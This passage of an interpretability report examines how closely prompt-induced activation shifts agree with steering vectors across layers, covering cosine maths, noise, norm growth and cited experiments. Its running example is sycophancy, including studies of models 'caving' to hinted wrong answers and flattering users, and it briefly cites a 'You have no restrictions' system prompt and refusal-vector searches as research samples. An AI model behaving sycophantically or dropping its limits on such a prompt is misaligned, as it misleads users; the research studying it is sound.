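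Researchers can check this in their own model without measuring any norms. When the additions are at right angles, the cosine between the shift at layer l and the shift at a later layer m is 1/G, and the same holds for the vector. The predicted agreement at layer m is then:

```
cos(d_m, v_m) = cos(d_l, v_l) × cos(d_l, d_m) × cos(v_l, v_m)
```

Suppose the shift and the steering vector have a cosine of 0.8 at layer l. Suppose also that the shift at layer m has a cosine of 0.7 with the shift at layer l, and that the same comparison for the vector gives 0.95. If the new parts of the shift and the vector were unrelated, their cosine at layer m would be about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.53. A measured value of 0.75 would mean that the new parts mostly agree, while 0.3 would mean that they partly oppose each other.

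To preserve the cosine, pure amplification must also be about the same for every input. Otherwise, inputs that are amplified more count for more in the averages. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norms at the last prompt token vary relatively little between inputs in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in most layers of Gemma models. A single growth factor per layer is therefore a better approximation for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma.

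### Outweighed or erased

A low cosine near the output could mean that later layers have removed the direction that the prompt and the steering vector shared, or that the direction is still there and other content outweighs it. The cosine can be identical in both cases. In the following example, the shift and the vector share a part of length 0.89, and each has a part of its own of length 0.45:

| What later layers do | Dot product | Length of shift | Length of vector | Cosine |
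|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Amplify everything | 4.65 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.80 |
| Add unrelated content | 0.80 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Erase 80% of the shared part | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The dot product and the two lengths should therefore be reported with the cosine. If the cosine falls while the dot product holds steady and the lengths increase, new content is outweighing the shared part. If the dot product also falls, later layers are probably erasing the shared part.

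This test isn't conclusive, because layers can erase an old shared part and add a new one of the same size, which leaves the dot product unchanged. To rule that out, researchers can project later shifts onto the middle layer's steering vector, which is kept fixed to test whether the old content is still present. In the example, the projection stays at 0.80 if later layers add unrelated content and drops to 0.16 if they erase most of the shared part. A cosine shouldn't be used here, because it would fall in both cases.

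There is some reason to expect outweighing. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a sublayer in a pre-norm model receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so it has little information about how large the stream is at a given token. To erase something, the sublayer would have to subtract exactly the right amount, so adding something larger is easier. But the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly writes against the stream, so at least partial erasure also seems to occur.

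The same rescaling can reduce the influence of content that remains in the stream. Suppose the shift's projection onto the steering vector is 0.8 and the activation's norm is 10. After division by the norm, the next sublayer receives a projection of 0.08. If the norm grows by a factor of 2.41 while the original projection stays at 0.8, a later sublayer receives 0.033 and, with the same weights, would respond 41% as strongly.

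However, later sublayers have different weights. Norms grow fairly predictably from layer to layer, so training can compensate with a larger gain or larger weights in the relevant direction. A gain 2.41 times as large would bring the 0.033 back to 0.08. The outweighed content also remains available after rescaling. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* found that classifiers trained on normalized activations recognized concepts about as well as classifiers trained on raw ones, while classifiers given only the norm did little better than chance. This doesn't show that the model uses the information.

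Steering vectors lose influence in the same way when a developer adds them at a later layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that adding a vector and then normalizing is equivalent to rotating the activation. A vector of length 20 at right angles to the activation rotates it by 26 degrees at the norm of 40.8 that Shin measured at layer 7, but by only 2 degrees at 547.3. A sweep that uses the same vector length at every layer could therefore make late layers look unresponsive just because their activations are large.

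In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) avoids this by dividing the length of the added vector by the layer's mean activation norm. In one experiment on four models, Raj set this ratio to 0.2 at seven depths and measured how much other behaviors changed when one was steered. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. Since the ratio was the same at every depth, growing norms can't explain that peak. But this peak is in the effect of steering, and agreement between prompts and vectors need not peak at the same layer.

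### A comparison without large norms

Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic residual network makes a more direct test possible. The model stores the direction of the stream and its norm separately. Each layer reads only the direction. The model then removes the part of the layer's output that lies along the stream, scales the rest to match the stream's length, and adds a learned fraction s of it:

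```
new direction = (old direction + s × scaled output) / √(1 + s²)
new norm      = old norm × √(1 + s²)
```

With s = 0.3, a layer turns the stream by 17 degrees and increases its norm by 4.4%, whatever the norm already is. In an ordinary model, the same output would turn the stream less as the stream's norm grew.

Figliolia and Millidge trained ordinary and norm-agnostic models at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers. At 18 layers, norms were about 120 times smaller in the norm-agnostic model than in the ordinary one. The total angle by which the layers rotated the residual stream grew roughly in proportion to depth in the norm-agnostic models, but more slowly in the ordinary ones. Large norms therefore seem to limit how much the later layers of ordinary models can change the stream's direction.

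Researchers could compute a layer profile for each model in such a pair, using the same instruction and steering examples. They should divide every activation by its length in both models, because the norm-agnostic model's layers work only with directions. If unrelated additions cause the late fall, it should be at least as steep in the norm-agnostic model, since its later layers keep changing the stream's direction. If the fall mostly disappears, the likelier cause is something that accompanies large norms, such as a few coordinates with extreme values. Figliolia and Millidge report that their design also reduces such outliers, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the outliers from that of the norm itself.

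Other model designs could help test whether growing norms cause the late fall. *LayerRoPE* lists several that limit growth, including one that multiplies each sublayer's normalized input by 1/√(l + 1) at layer l and otherwise keeps the ordinary residual stream. Franke and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one that rescales the stream to length one after every update, which prevents any growth. If the late fall has the same shape in all of these models, growing norms are probably not the cause.

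The existing norm-agnostic models are probably too small for this test. They have 900 million parameters and use 150 million of them per token, and Figliolia and Millidge trained them on 50 billion tokens. Without further training to follow instructions, they are unlikely to respond reliably to a prompt such as "be sycophantic". Both models in a pair would need the same further training.

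## Explaining the rise in early layers and the divergence near the output

The cosine similarity between a prompt-induced shift and a steering vector can be low in early layers because the model hasn't yet combined the instruction's words into a request, or because the measurement there is poor. Near the output, the similarity can fall because the model represents the behavior differently, or because researchers are comparing activations that precede different words. The curve can look the same whichever explanation is right, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

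### A shift that starts at zero

At the last token of the prompt, the shift starts at exactly zero in most current models, because this template token has the same embedding with and without the instruction. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and Qwen, add nothing to the embedding for position and instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, so both runs start from the same vector. The zero shift makes the cosine 0 / 0, which is undefined. Some software returns 0, which puts a false first point on the curve.

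Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token embedding. If a ten-token instruction moves the last token from position 20 to position 30, the shift at the embedding layer is the difference between those two position vectors. Its cosine with a steering vector is well defined but unrelated to the instruction's meaning. Putting neutral text of the same length as the instruction in the baseline prompt removes this difference.

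The instruction can reach the last token only through attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the instruction comes before the question and receives a share w of the weight. In the first layer, the other tokens have the same embeddings and the same distances from the last token as before, so their weights all shrink by the same factor, 1 - w:

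```
without the instruction:  m_rest
with the instruction:     (1 - w) × m_rest + w × m_instruction
shift:                    w × (m_instruction - m_rest)
```

Here m_instruction and m_rest are the weighted averages over the instruction and over the rest of the prompt. If the instruction gets 5% of the attention weight, the head's output moves only 5% of the way from m_rest to m_instruction. Part of this small shift comes from attention moving away from the question, which any added text would cause.

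The first layer also receives the instruction as separate words, before any layer has combined "never" with "sycophantic", so "be sycophantic" and "never be sycophantic" probably cause similar shifts there. Running both instructions can test this. If their shifts have about the same cosine with the sycophancy vector at some layer, the similarity to the vector there probably comes from the words they share. The layer where the two cosines separate is a better sign of where the model represents the request itself.

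### How noise lowers the cosine

Even a small shift can point the same way for every question, because subtracting paired runs removes everything they have in common. But the part of the shift caused by attention moving away from the question varies between questions. Rounding adds more noise, since many models run in bfloat16, a number format whose rounding can change each value by up to 0.4%. Steering vectors can be noisier still if the positive and negative examples cover different topics, because the topic differences only partly average out.

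Suppose each measured vector is the true vector plus an independent error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error is nearly at right angles to everything else, so it leaves the dot product almost unchanged but makes the vectors longer. The reliability of an estimate is the share of its squared length that isn't error:

```
reliability of d = |true d|² / (|true d|² + |error|²)

observed cosine = true cosine × √(reliability of d × reliability of v)
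```

With a true cosine of 0.8 at every layer, the observed cosine depends only on the noise:

| Length of each true vector relative to its error | Reliability of each | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If the shift and the vector both become more reliable through the early layers, the curve rises from 0.20 to 0.72 even though the true agreement stays the same. Adding examples improves reliability, but slowly. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so raising reliability from 0.25 to 0.90 takes 27 times as many examples.

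The split-half check estimates reliability at each layer. The cosine r between the two halves' vectors is the reliability of an estimate from half the data, and the reliability for the full set is 2r / (1 + r), so a split-half cosine of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.75. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) used such a split, between two groups of patients, to set the ceiling for the cosine between two directions, instead of assuming that a perfect match would give 1.

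The ceiling can be low. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. Two anger directions, each built from a different half of the speakers, had a cosine of 0.65. Across the same halves, anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, nearly as high as anger's agreement with itself. Building both directions from the same speakers also raised the cosines, and the paper attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to the shared voices. The formula doesn't cover this effect because it assumes independent errors.

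Individual examples give another estimate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the average cosine between a steering vector and the differences that went into it. If a single difference typically has a cosine of c with the true vector, n examples give:

```
reliability = n c² / (n c² + 1 - c²)
```

With 100 examples, the reliability is 0.50 if c is 0.1 and 0.91 if c is 0.3. When there are few examples, the measured average is slightly higher than c because each difference is also used to compute the vector.

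Dividing the observed cosine by √(reliability of d × reliability of v) gives an estimate of the true cosine. This works poorly in layers where reliability is very low. If both reliabilities are 0.25, for example, the correction multiplies the observed cosine and any error in it by four. Leaving such layers out of the curve is safer than correcting them.

### Early steering vectors that resemble words

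Even a reliable steering vector from an early layer can represent the wrong thing. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They extracted vectors for habits such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking (dropping one approach and trying another). At each layer, they compared the vector with every token's embedding and kept the highest cosine similarity. They did the same with the unembedding vectors, which the model uses at the end to score each possible next token.

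In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors from the first layers closely resembled token embeddings. Adding these vectors had a large estimated effect on the output, but Venhoff and colleagues attributed this to particular tokens, excluded those layers, and steered at layer 12 instead. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not show this pattern, so this explanation has to be checked for each model.

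In early layers, a steering vector for backtracking, for example, may largely represent the word "Wait", because backtracking passages often start with it. The last template token is not that word, so the prompt-induced shift measured there would agree little with the vector. With freely written answers, shared vocabulary raises agreement.

The highest of many cosines needs to be compared with the highest expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's best match among 128,000 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.08.

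### Where system prompts change the model

The early part of the curve also depends on where in a model an instruction takes effect, which varies widely. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran 100 questions through 17 models with 20 different system prompts. They measured the effect with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the tokens' activations are arranged relative to one another with and without the system prompt. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is the same, apart from rotation and overall scale. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA was below 0.95, which is about 16 standard deviations below the average for identical prompts (0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003).

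These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a medical doctor specializing in cardiology." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

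Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. Among personas, prompts that demanded a more unusual style changed a larger share of layers, from 36.2% for a kindergarten teacher to 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor. "Be sycophantic" is closest to a persona prompt, so it would probably change many layers in most models.

Results varied even more between models than between prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the share of changed layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. In Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, CKA fell most steeply within the first 6% of the layers. In Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters, it fell most steeply in the last 6%. Averaging the profiles across models would hide these differences.

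However, CKA can miss the kind of change that steering makes. It subtracts the average over tokens, so adding the same vector to every token leaves the score at 1. A safety prompt could therefore move all tokens a long way along a refusal direction without lowering the layer's score. Usama and Chang also prove that a small shift lowers CKA in proportion to its squared length, so opposite shifts get nearly the same score. The layer profiles for their safety prompts and for the prompt "You have no restrictions" had a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that both kinds of prompt engage identical pathways, but the profiles would look much the same if the prompts pushed activations in opposite directions.

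They also trained a classifier at each layer to identify the type of system prompt from the prompt-induced shift. It was right at least 85% of the time at every layer and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% by chance. Early shifts therefore aren't mostly noise. But with only 19 prompts in this test, the classifier may have recognized the wording of individual prompts. Holding out entire prompts from training would show whether it had learned the type. An early shift that reliably reflects the wording could have a high split-half cosine and still agree poorly with a steering vector.

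### Turning toward the next word

Near the output, activations increasingly reflect which token comes next. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with prompts such as "Two months from March is". They first changed the activations at the starting month to resemble those of another month, which affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. They also changed the last token's activations to resemble those that precede a different answer, and this affected the answer mainly in the last third.

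In that last third, the angle between two tokens' activations also began to track how much the model's next-token predictions differed. Changing only the direction of the last token's activations altered the answer in these layers, while changing only their length had no effect at any layer. Haim and McNamee measured whole activations and intervened on a single task. If the same holds for prompt-induced shifts, cosine similarity in late layers depends largely on whether the shift and the steering vector make the same next words more likely.

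A steering vector averaged over many response tokens mixes activations that precede many different words, so the parts specific to each word mostly cancel. A shift measured at the last prompt token always comes just before the first word of the answer. If most sycophantic answers begin with "Great", averaging over questions doesn't remove that word's contribution.

Suppose the behavior contributes the same part, of length 1, to the shift and to the vector at every layer. In a middle layer, the next word adds a part of length 0.5 at each token. The shift keeps all of it, but averaging over 100 unrelated words shrinks it to 0.05 in the vector, so agreement is 0.89. In a late layer, the next word's part has length 2 in the shift and 0.2 in the vector, so agreement falls to 0.44 even though the behavior's part is unchanged.

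This also explains how agreement can increase in late layers. When researchers read both vectors at the last prompt token, the cosine similarity rises if the instruction and the examples lead to the same first word, such as the "I" that often starts a refusal.

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found a late increase of this kind while searching for refusal vectors. They took candidate vectors from every layer and each of the last five template tokens. They removed each candidate's direction from the activations for harmful prompts and measured whether the activations at the first output token became more like those for harmless prompts. They also added each candidate to the activations for harmless prompts and made the reverse comparison.

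In Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity peaked for vectors from layers 25 to 35 at four of the five tokens. At the last token, it rose sharply for vectors from later layers. Siu and colleagues think this is because the last token immediately precedes the first output token, so a change there strongly affects late activations without influencing the earlier layers where refusal forms. They treat these vectors as false positives, which look effective in the model's activations but don't steer refusal. Their method discards last-token vectors from layers beyond the other tokens' typical peak, and all vectors from the last fifth of the model.

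### Shifts that drift away from trained vectors

If the shift and the steering vector turn together with depth, the turning doesn't lower their agreement. Kocielnik and colleagues found that most of their risk-taking directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the same direction two layers away, and close to chance eight layers away. Cosines between different directions at the same layer still showed clear relationships. Averaging each vector over layers before comparing changed the results by a factor of about eight.

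The prompt-induced shift and the steering vector can diverge if the vector was trained. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* compared the shift caused by each of its vectors for mathematical reasoning with the vectors trained at later layers. This comparison resembles an agreement profile, except that an earlier steering vector causes the shift instead of a prompt.

These are the results for the layer-14 vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0. The last column is an estimate obtained by dividing the third column by the second, which removes the effect of variation between tokens:

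| Later layer | Cosine of individual shifts with the average shift | Cosine of individual shifts with that layer's own vector | Cosine of the average shift with that vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 22 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Noise can't explain the low values at layer 25, because the individual shifts still had a cosine of 0.50 with their average. Yet the layer-14 and layer-25 vectors worked about equally well, raising average accuracy from 14.3% to 40.0% and 38.2%, respectively. To test whether the direction mattered, the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 at right angles to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

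A trained steering vector is an input to the layers after it, so training selects for whatever those layers respond to. A prompt-induced shift also contains what earlier layers have computed from the instruction. The two could therefore diverge in late layers even if they lead to the same behavior. This should matter less for a difference-in-means vector, which also contains what earlier layers have computed.

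Training vectors at many layers together adds another complication, because each vector only has to supply what the others don't. Heyman and Vandeputte found that in Llama-3.2-3B, sycophancy vectors from different joint-training methods had low cosine similarity with one another, even at layers where the steered activations closely matched those under a prompt.

### The last layer and a weak point before it

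A vector added at the last layer passes through no later layers, so it can only act by directly changing the scores of possible next tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector had a cosine of 0.37 with the unembedding vector for "To", far higher than a random vector's best match would be. It acted mostly on the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step", but its highest cosine with any token's unembedding vector was only 0.12.

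A steering vector that promotes a particular opening word will agree with a prompt-induced shift only if the prompt favors the same word. For an ordinary instruction, low agreement at the last layer would therefore be weak evidence about how the model represents the behavior.

A single normalization step can also make a steering vector unusually weak. In the same Qwen model, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Training a vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the lost performance, so that step must have been limiting the layer-24 vector's effect.

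The cosines drop sharply at the same place. The shift caused by the layer-23 vector had a cosine of 0.68 with layer 24's vector but only 0.17 with layer 25's. In an agreement profile, a drop like this could look like a sudden change in how the model represents the instruction, even if the prompt-induced shift changed smoothly.

The curve can also drop at the end because growing norms give more weight to unrelated additions, or because the software normalizes the final hidden state.

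### Separating real changes from measurement effects

A change in representation means that the layer itself encodes the instruction or the behavior differently from its neighbors. By that standard, only some of these causes count:

| Cause | Sign in the data | Check | Change in representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift yet at the embedding layer | First cosine is missing or exactly 0 | Plot the length of the shift | No |
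| Noise | Low split-half cosine | Add examples and see whether the cosine rises | No |
| The instruction's words aren't combined yet | Similar cosines for an instruction and its negation | Find the layer where the two curves separate | Yes |
| The early steering vector represents words | High cosine with a token embedding | Rebuild it from examples with different wording | Yes, but low agreement reflects the examples too |
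| The shift precedes one word and the vector averages over many | The late shift resembles an unembedding vector | Read both over the same response tokens | The turn toward the next word is real, but the behavior's direction may be unchanged |
| The vector was trained as an input to later layers | Agreement falls for trained vectors only | Repeat with a difference in means | No |
| Normalization weakens the vector at one layer | A sudden break where steering also works poorly | Train a vector just after the normalization | No |
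| The model encodes the behavior differently in late layers | Agreement falls although both vectors are reliable | Match the tokens and the type of vector, and see whether the fall remains | Yes |

The late separation of the harmfulness and refusal directions that Chua and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B is probably a real change. Each direction still aligned with the version of itself computed from different tokens, so neither noise nor token choice is a likely explanation.

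## Testing whether agreement in direction means agreement in effect

Even if agreement between the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector peaks in the middle layers, and no measurement problem explains the peak, the shared direction might not be what makes the model sycophantic. An instruction can move activations along a direction that has little effect on later layers, and a steering vector can work through a component that the instruction never produces. To test whether the shared direction causes sycophancy, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change.

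### Whether a peak marks the best layers for steering

The most extensive evidence comes from Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (rank-1 steering means steering along a single direction). They studied 20 concepts, from sycophancy to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each concept they combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 questions. At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted the activations under the negative instruction from those under the positive one, which gave 500 differences per layer. Their measure, prompt-boundary alignment, is the average cosine between these differences:

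```
alignment at layer l = mean of cos(difference i, difference j) over all pairs i, j
```

Alignment is high where an instruction moves activations in nearly the same direction regardless of the question. It compares prompt effects only with each other, so it isn't agreement in the sense used in this report.

Robertson and colleagues then steered at every fifth layer, with vectors averaged over response tokens. Steering was much more likely to work well at layers with high alignment, and which layers those were differed a lot between concepts. This makes sense because a steering vector adds the same change for every question, so it can best imitate an instruction at layers where the instruction's effect hardly depends on the question.

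They also tested whether alignment could shorten the search for a good layer and steering strength. An automated search tried 50 combinations and scored each from 0 to 100 for how well the answers expressed the concept and stayed coherent. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. The small change in score matters more than the drop in trials, because each search was compared with its own best result, and a search limited to bad layers could also finish early. The restriction was mild in Gemma-2-2B, where 15 layers are more than half the model, but in Llama-3.3-70B they are less than a fifth, and the best score still rose by 0.8 points.

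The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Most of these failures occurred where the alignment profile at the last prompt token had little relation to the profile over response tokens. A profile from a single readout position can therefore point to the wrong layers.

The averaged shift for "be sycophantic" may be a poor match for many individual questions, even at the layer where agreement peaks. Robertson and colleagues found that, on average, 42% of the variation in direction came from the question, 16% from the wording of the instruction, and the rest from particular combinations of the two. Sycophancy was one of the concepts whose direction consistently depended on the question.

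In a smaller experiment, steering worked best at the layers where the activations for two kinds of prompt began to separate. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts designed to elicit either honest answers or manipulative ones, such as answers that imply false expertise. At the last token, the cosine similarity between activations for the two kinds of prompt stayed above 0.95 up to layer 7, then fell steeply to about 0.75 by layer 15. The researchers also used one example to train an honesty vector at each layer, with the aim of making the honest answer more likely after a prompt designed to elicit manipulation. The vectors favored honest answers up to layer 17 and worked best at layers 8 to 13.

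So steering worked best while the prompts were separating, and was already weaker by layer 15, where the prompts were much further apart. Picking the layer with the greatest separation could easily mean steering too late.

These cosines compare whole activations, which makes the early layers look less affected than they are. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.95 still differ by a vector 32% as long as either one. The trained steering vectors were much longer after layer 13. Eshuijs and colleagues interpret this as a sign that steering gets harder in later layers, though larger activations there could explain part of the increase.

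### Similar directions with different effects

Even at a layer where steering works, two vectors with a high cosine can change behavior by very different amounts. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a form of sycophancy they call caving, in which a model gives a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B." They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, and built three vectors from prompts without any such hint:

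- The fine-tuning shift is the difference in activations between the base model and a version fine-tuned on assistant conversations, measured on multiple-choice questions.
- The dialogue shift is the change in the base model's activations when eight ordinary turns of conversation come before the question. It is a prompt-induced shift.
- The generic fine-tuning shift is the same as the fine-tuning shift, but measured on prompts that aren't multiple-choice questions.

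They added each vector to the base model at the last token of the prompt and counted how often it chose the hinted wrong answer. Where there are two values, they are for layers 12 and 14:

| Vector added | Cosine with the fine-tuning shift | Caving |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 |
| Random direction | – | 0.18 and 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning shift | 1 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Dialogue shift | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.62 |
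| Generic fine-tuning shift | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.28 |

The dialogue shift and the generic shift have about the same cosine similarity to the fine-tuning shift. Yet the dialogue shift produced 51% and 63% of the fine-tuning shift's increase in caving, while the generic shift produced only about 14%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that one can learn little from the cosine alone.

Some of the gap could come from length, because only the random direction was matched to the length of the fine-tuning shift. This is unlikely for the dialogue shift, since doubling or tripling its length in an earlier run never increased caving. No such test is reported for the generic shift.

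Two vectors can point in similar directions and still have different effects. If a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.7 with another vector, its component along that vector has length 0.7 and its component at right angles has length 0.71, so the unshared part is about as long as the shared part. Two vectors can even be at right angles to each other when each has a cosine of 0.7 with a third.

### Different directions with similar effects

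Vectors that point in different directions can probably also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* tried to make models mention hints in their written reasoning, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. The researchers built two vectors as differences in means and trained two others to make chosen responses more likely. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, all four vectors increased the share of Gemma-3-12B's answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. Yet the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the differences in means, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04.

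However, the cosines come from vectors built for GPQA, a harder set of science questions. On GPQA, the main difference-in-means vector increased mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The clear effects and the near-zero cosines therefore come from different experiments, and we can't be certain that the MMLU vectors were also at right angles.

A simple example shows how both mismatches can arise. Suppose later layers respond only to the sum of two coordinates:

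| Vector | Cosine with (1, 0) | Effect (sum of the coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, -1) | 0.71 | 0 |

The vector at right angles to (1, 0) has the same effect, and the similar one has none. Real models respond in more complicated ways, but similarity and effect can differ for the same reason. Cosine similarity gives every direction equal weight, while later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others.

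### How closely steering reproduces a prompt's activations

A cosine between two averages also ignores how strongly the instruction moves each token. Heyman and Vandeputte included this in a stricter comparison. They took responses that models had given under an instruction and ran the same text through the model with the instruction, with steering instead, and with neither. They then compared the two accumulated shifts, each measured from the run with neither:

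```
relative error at layer l = |prompt's shift - steering's shift| / |prompt's shift|
```

The error is 0 when steering reproduces the prompt's activations exactly, and 1 when the steered activations are as far from the prompted ones as unsteered activations are. The error between different instructions that ask for the same trait serves as a reference, since even equivalent prompts don't produce identical activations.

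For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at layer 16 alone pushed the error above 1 at that layer, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1, and other models and traits showed similar trends. By layer 26, the effect of a constant steering vector had also begun to vary across tokens in much the same way as the prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly correct the unnatural activations. If so, the effects of a prompt and a vector can become more alike after the layer where researchers usually compare them.

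An error above 1 doesn't require low agreement. If the steering shift is k times as long as the prompt's shift and their cosine is c, then:

```
relative error = √(1 + k² - 2kc)
```

A steering shift can point in a good direction and still be much too strong. With a cosine of 0.8, the error is 0.63 if the steering and prompt-induced shifts are equally long, but 1.34 if the steering shift is twice as long.

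Differences between tokens make this worse. The prompt's effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become sycophantic or not. Suppose an instruction shifts the activations at four tokens exactly along the steering vector, by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4. The average shift has length 1, so adding a vector of length 1 at every token matches the average perfectly, and agreement is 1. But steering is five times as strong as the prompt at the first three tokens, and the relative errors at the four tokens are 4, 4, 4 and 0.71.

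To see whether this affects behavior, Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions whose strength depends on each token's activations. These are the results for steering Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16, on response tokens only. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior, with the strength set so that the answers were equally coherent:

| Steering method | Trait score |
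|---|---|
| Difference in means, same strength at every token | 46.1 |
| Trained to match the prompt's activations, same strength at every token | 78.1 |
| Trained to match the prompt's activations, strength varies by token | 91.8 |

Training the vector accounted for most of the improvement, and varying the strength added another 13.7 points. When the answers had to be as coherent as those from prompting, this method scored 71.2, still below the prompt's 91.5.

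Steering at every layer closed the gap, and vectors trained together at all layers scored 95.8 at the same coherence even with a constant strength. When the strength also varied by token, the activations from layer 10 onward were closer to the prompt's activations than an equivalent instruction's were. The researchers trained the method to minimize this difference, so a low error is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary steering vector. But they measured the error on new questions, and the result shows that simple interventions can imitate a sycophancy prompt very closely.

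### One mechanism or several

As Heyman and Vandeputte summarize it, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompts and steering vectors work in fundamentally the same way, by changing the model's degree of belief that a hidden concept applies. For sycophancy, the concept might be that the user wants flattery. The two methods could then have the same effect even if they shift activations in different directions at some layers, as long as they change this belief in the same way.

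The caving experiments also suggest that a prompt and fine-tuning make the model cave largely through the same attention heads, although the vectors for the eight dialogue turns and the full fine-tuning had cosines of only 0.64 and 0.72. Gupta and colleagues identified a few heads that cause much of the caving in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They then put the dialogue turns in front of the base model's prompts, which made it cave on many questions. Resetting six of the heads to their outputs without the hint restored the correct answer in 53% of these cases, while resetting six random heads restored at most 7%. In base models that they had fine-tuned on just 200 ordinary assistant examples, resetting eight heads restored 54% to 73%. But this compares a prompt with fine-tuning, and a typical steering vector might act through other heads.

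Experiments with formatting instructions suggest that prompts and steering vectors work through partly different mechanisms. Heyman and Vandeputte trained single-layer interventions for instructions such as writing only in lowercase. They trained one version to match the prompt's activations and another only to make the instructed response more likely. In Phi-3-mini, outputs followed the format 29.3% of the time with the first version, 62.8% with the second, and 72.5% with the prompt. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference in activations, which suggests that a single direction can't capture what those prompts do. A single direction could still often produce the right format, so it must have worked at least partly in a different way from the prompt.

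Combining the prompt with the second version raised the rate to 89.8%. The increase could come from two separate mechanisms or from a stronger effect through a single mechanism.

The result was reversed for personality traits. Matching the prompt's activations worked at least as well as training on the response alone in nearly all single-layer comparisons. Since "be sycophantic" asks for a personality trait, it is a more promising case for a shared mechanism than a formatting instruction.

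### Removing and restoring the shared part

Researchers can test this directly for a particular model and instruction. At each layer, they split the prompt-induced shift d into a shared part s, which lies along the steering vector v, and a remainder r:

```
s = v × (d · v) / |v|²
r = d - s
```

Researchers should compute d separately for each question and token, because an average would hide the variation in strength. They should compute the steering vector from a separate set of questions.

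If agreement is 0.6 and the shift has length 10, the part of the shift along the steering direction has length 6 and the remainder has length 8. So even where agreement peaks at a fairly high value, more of the shift can lie outside the steering direction than along it.

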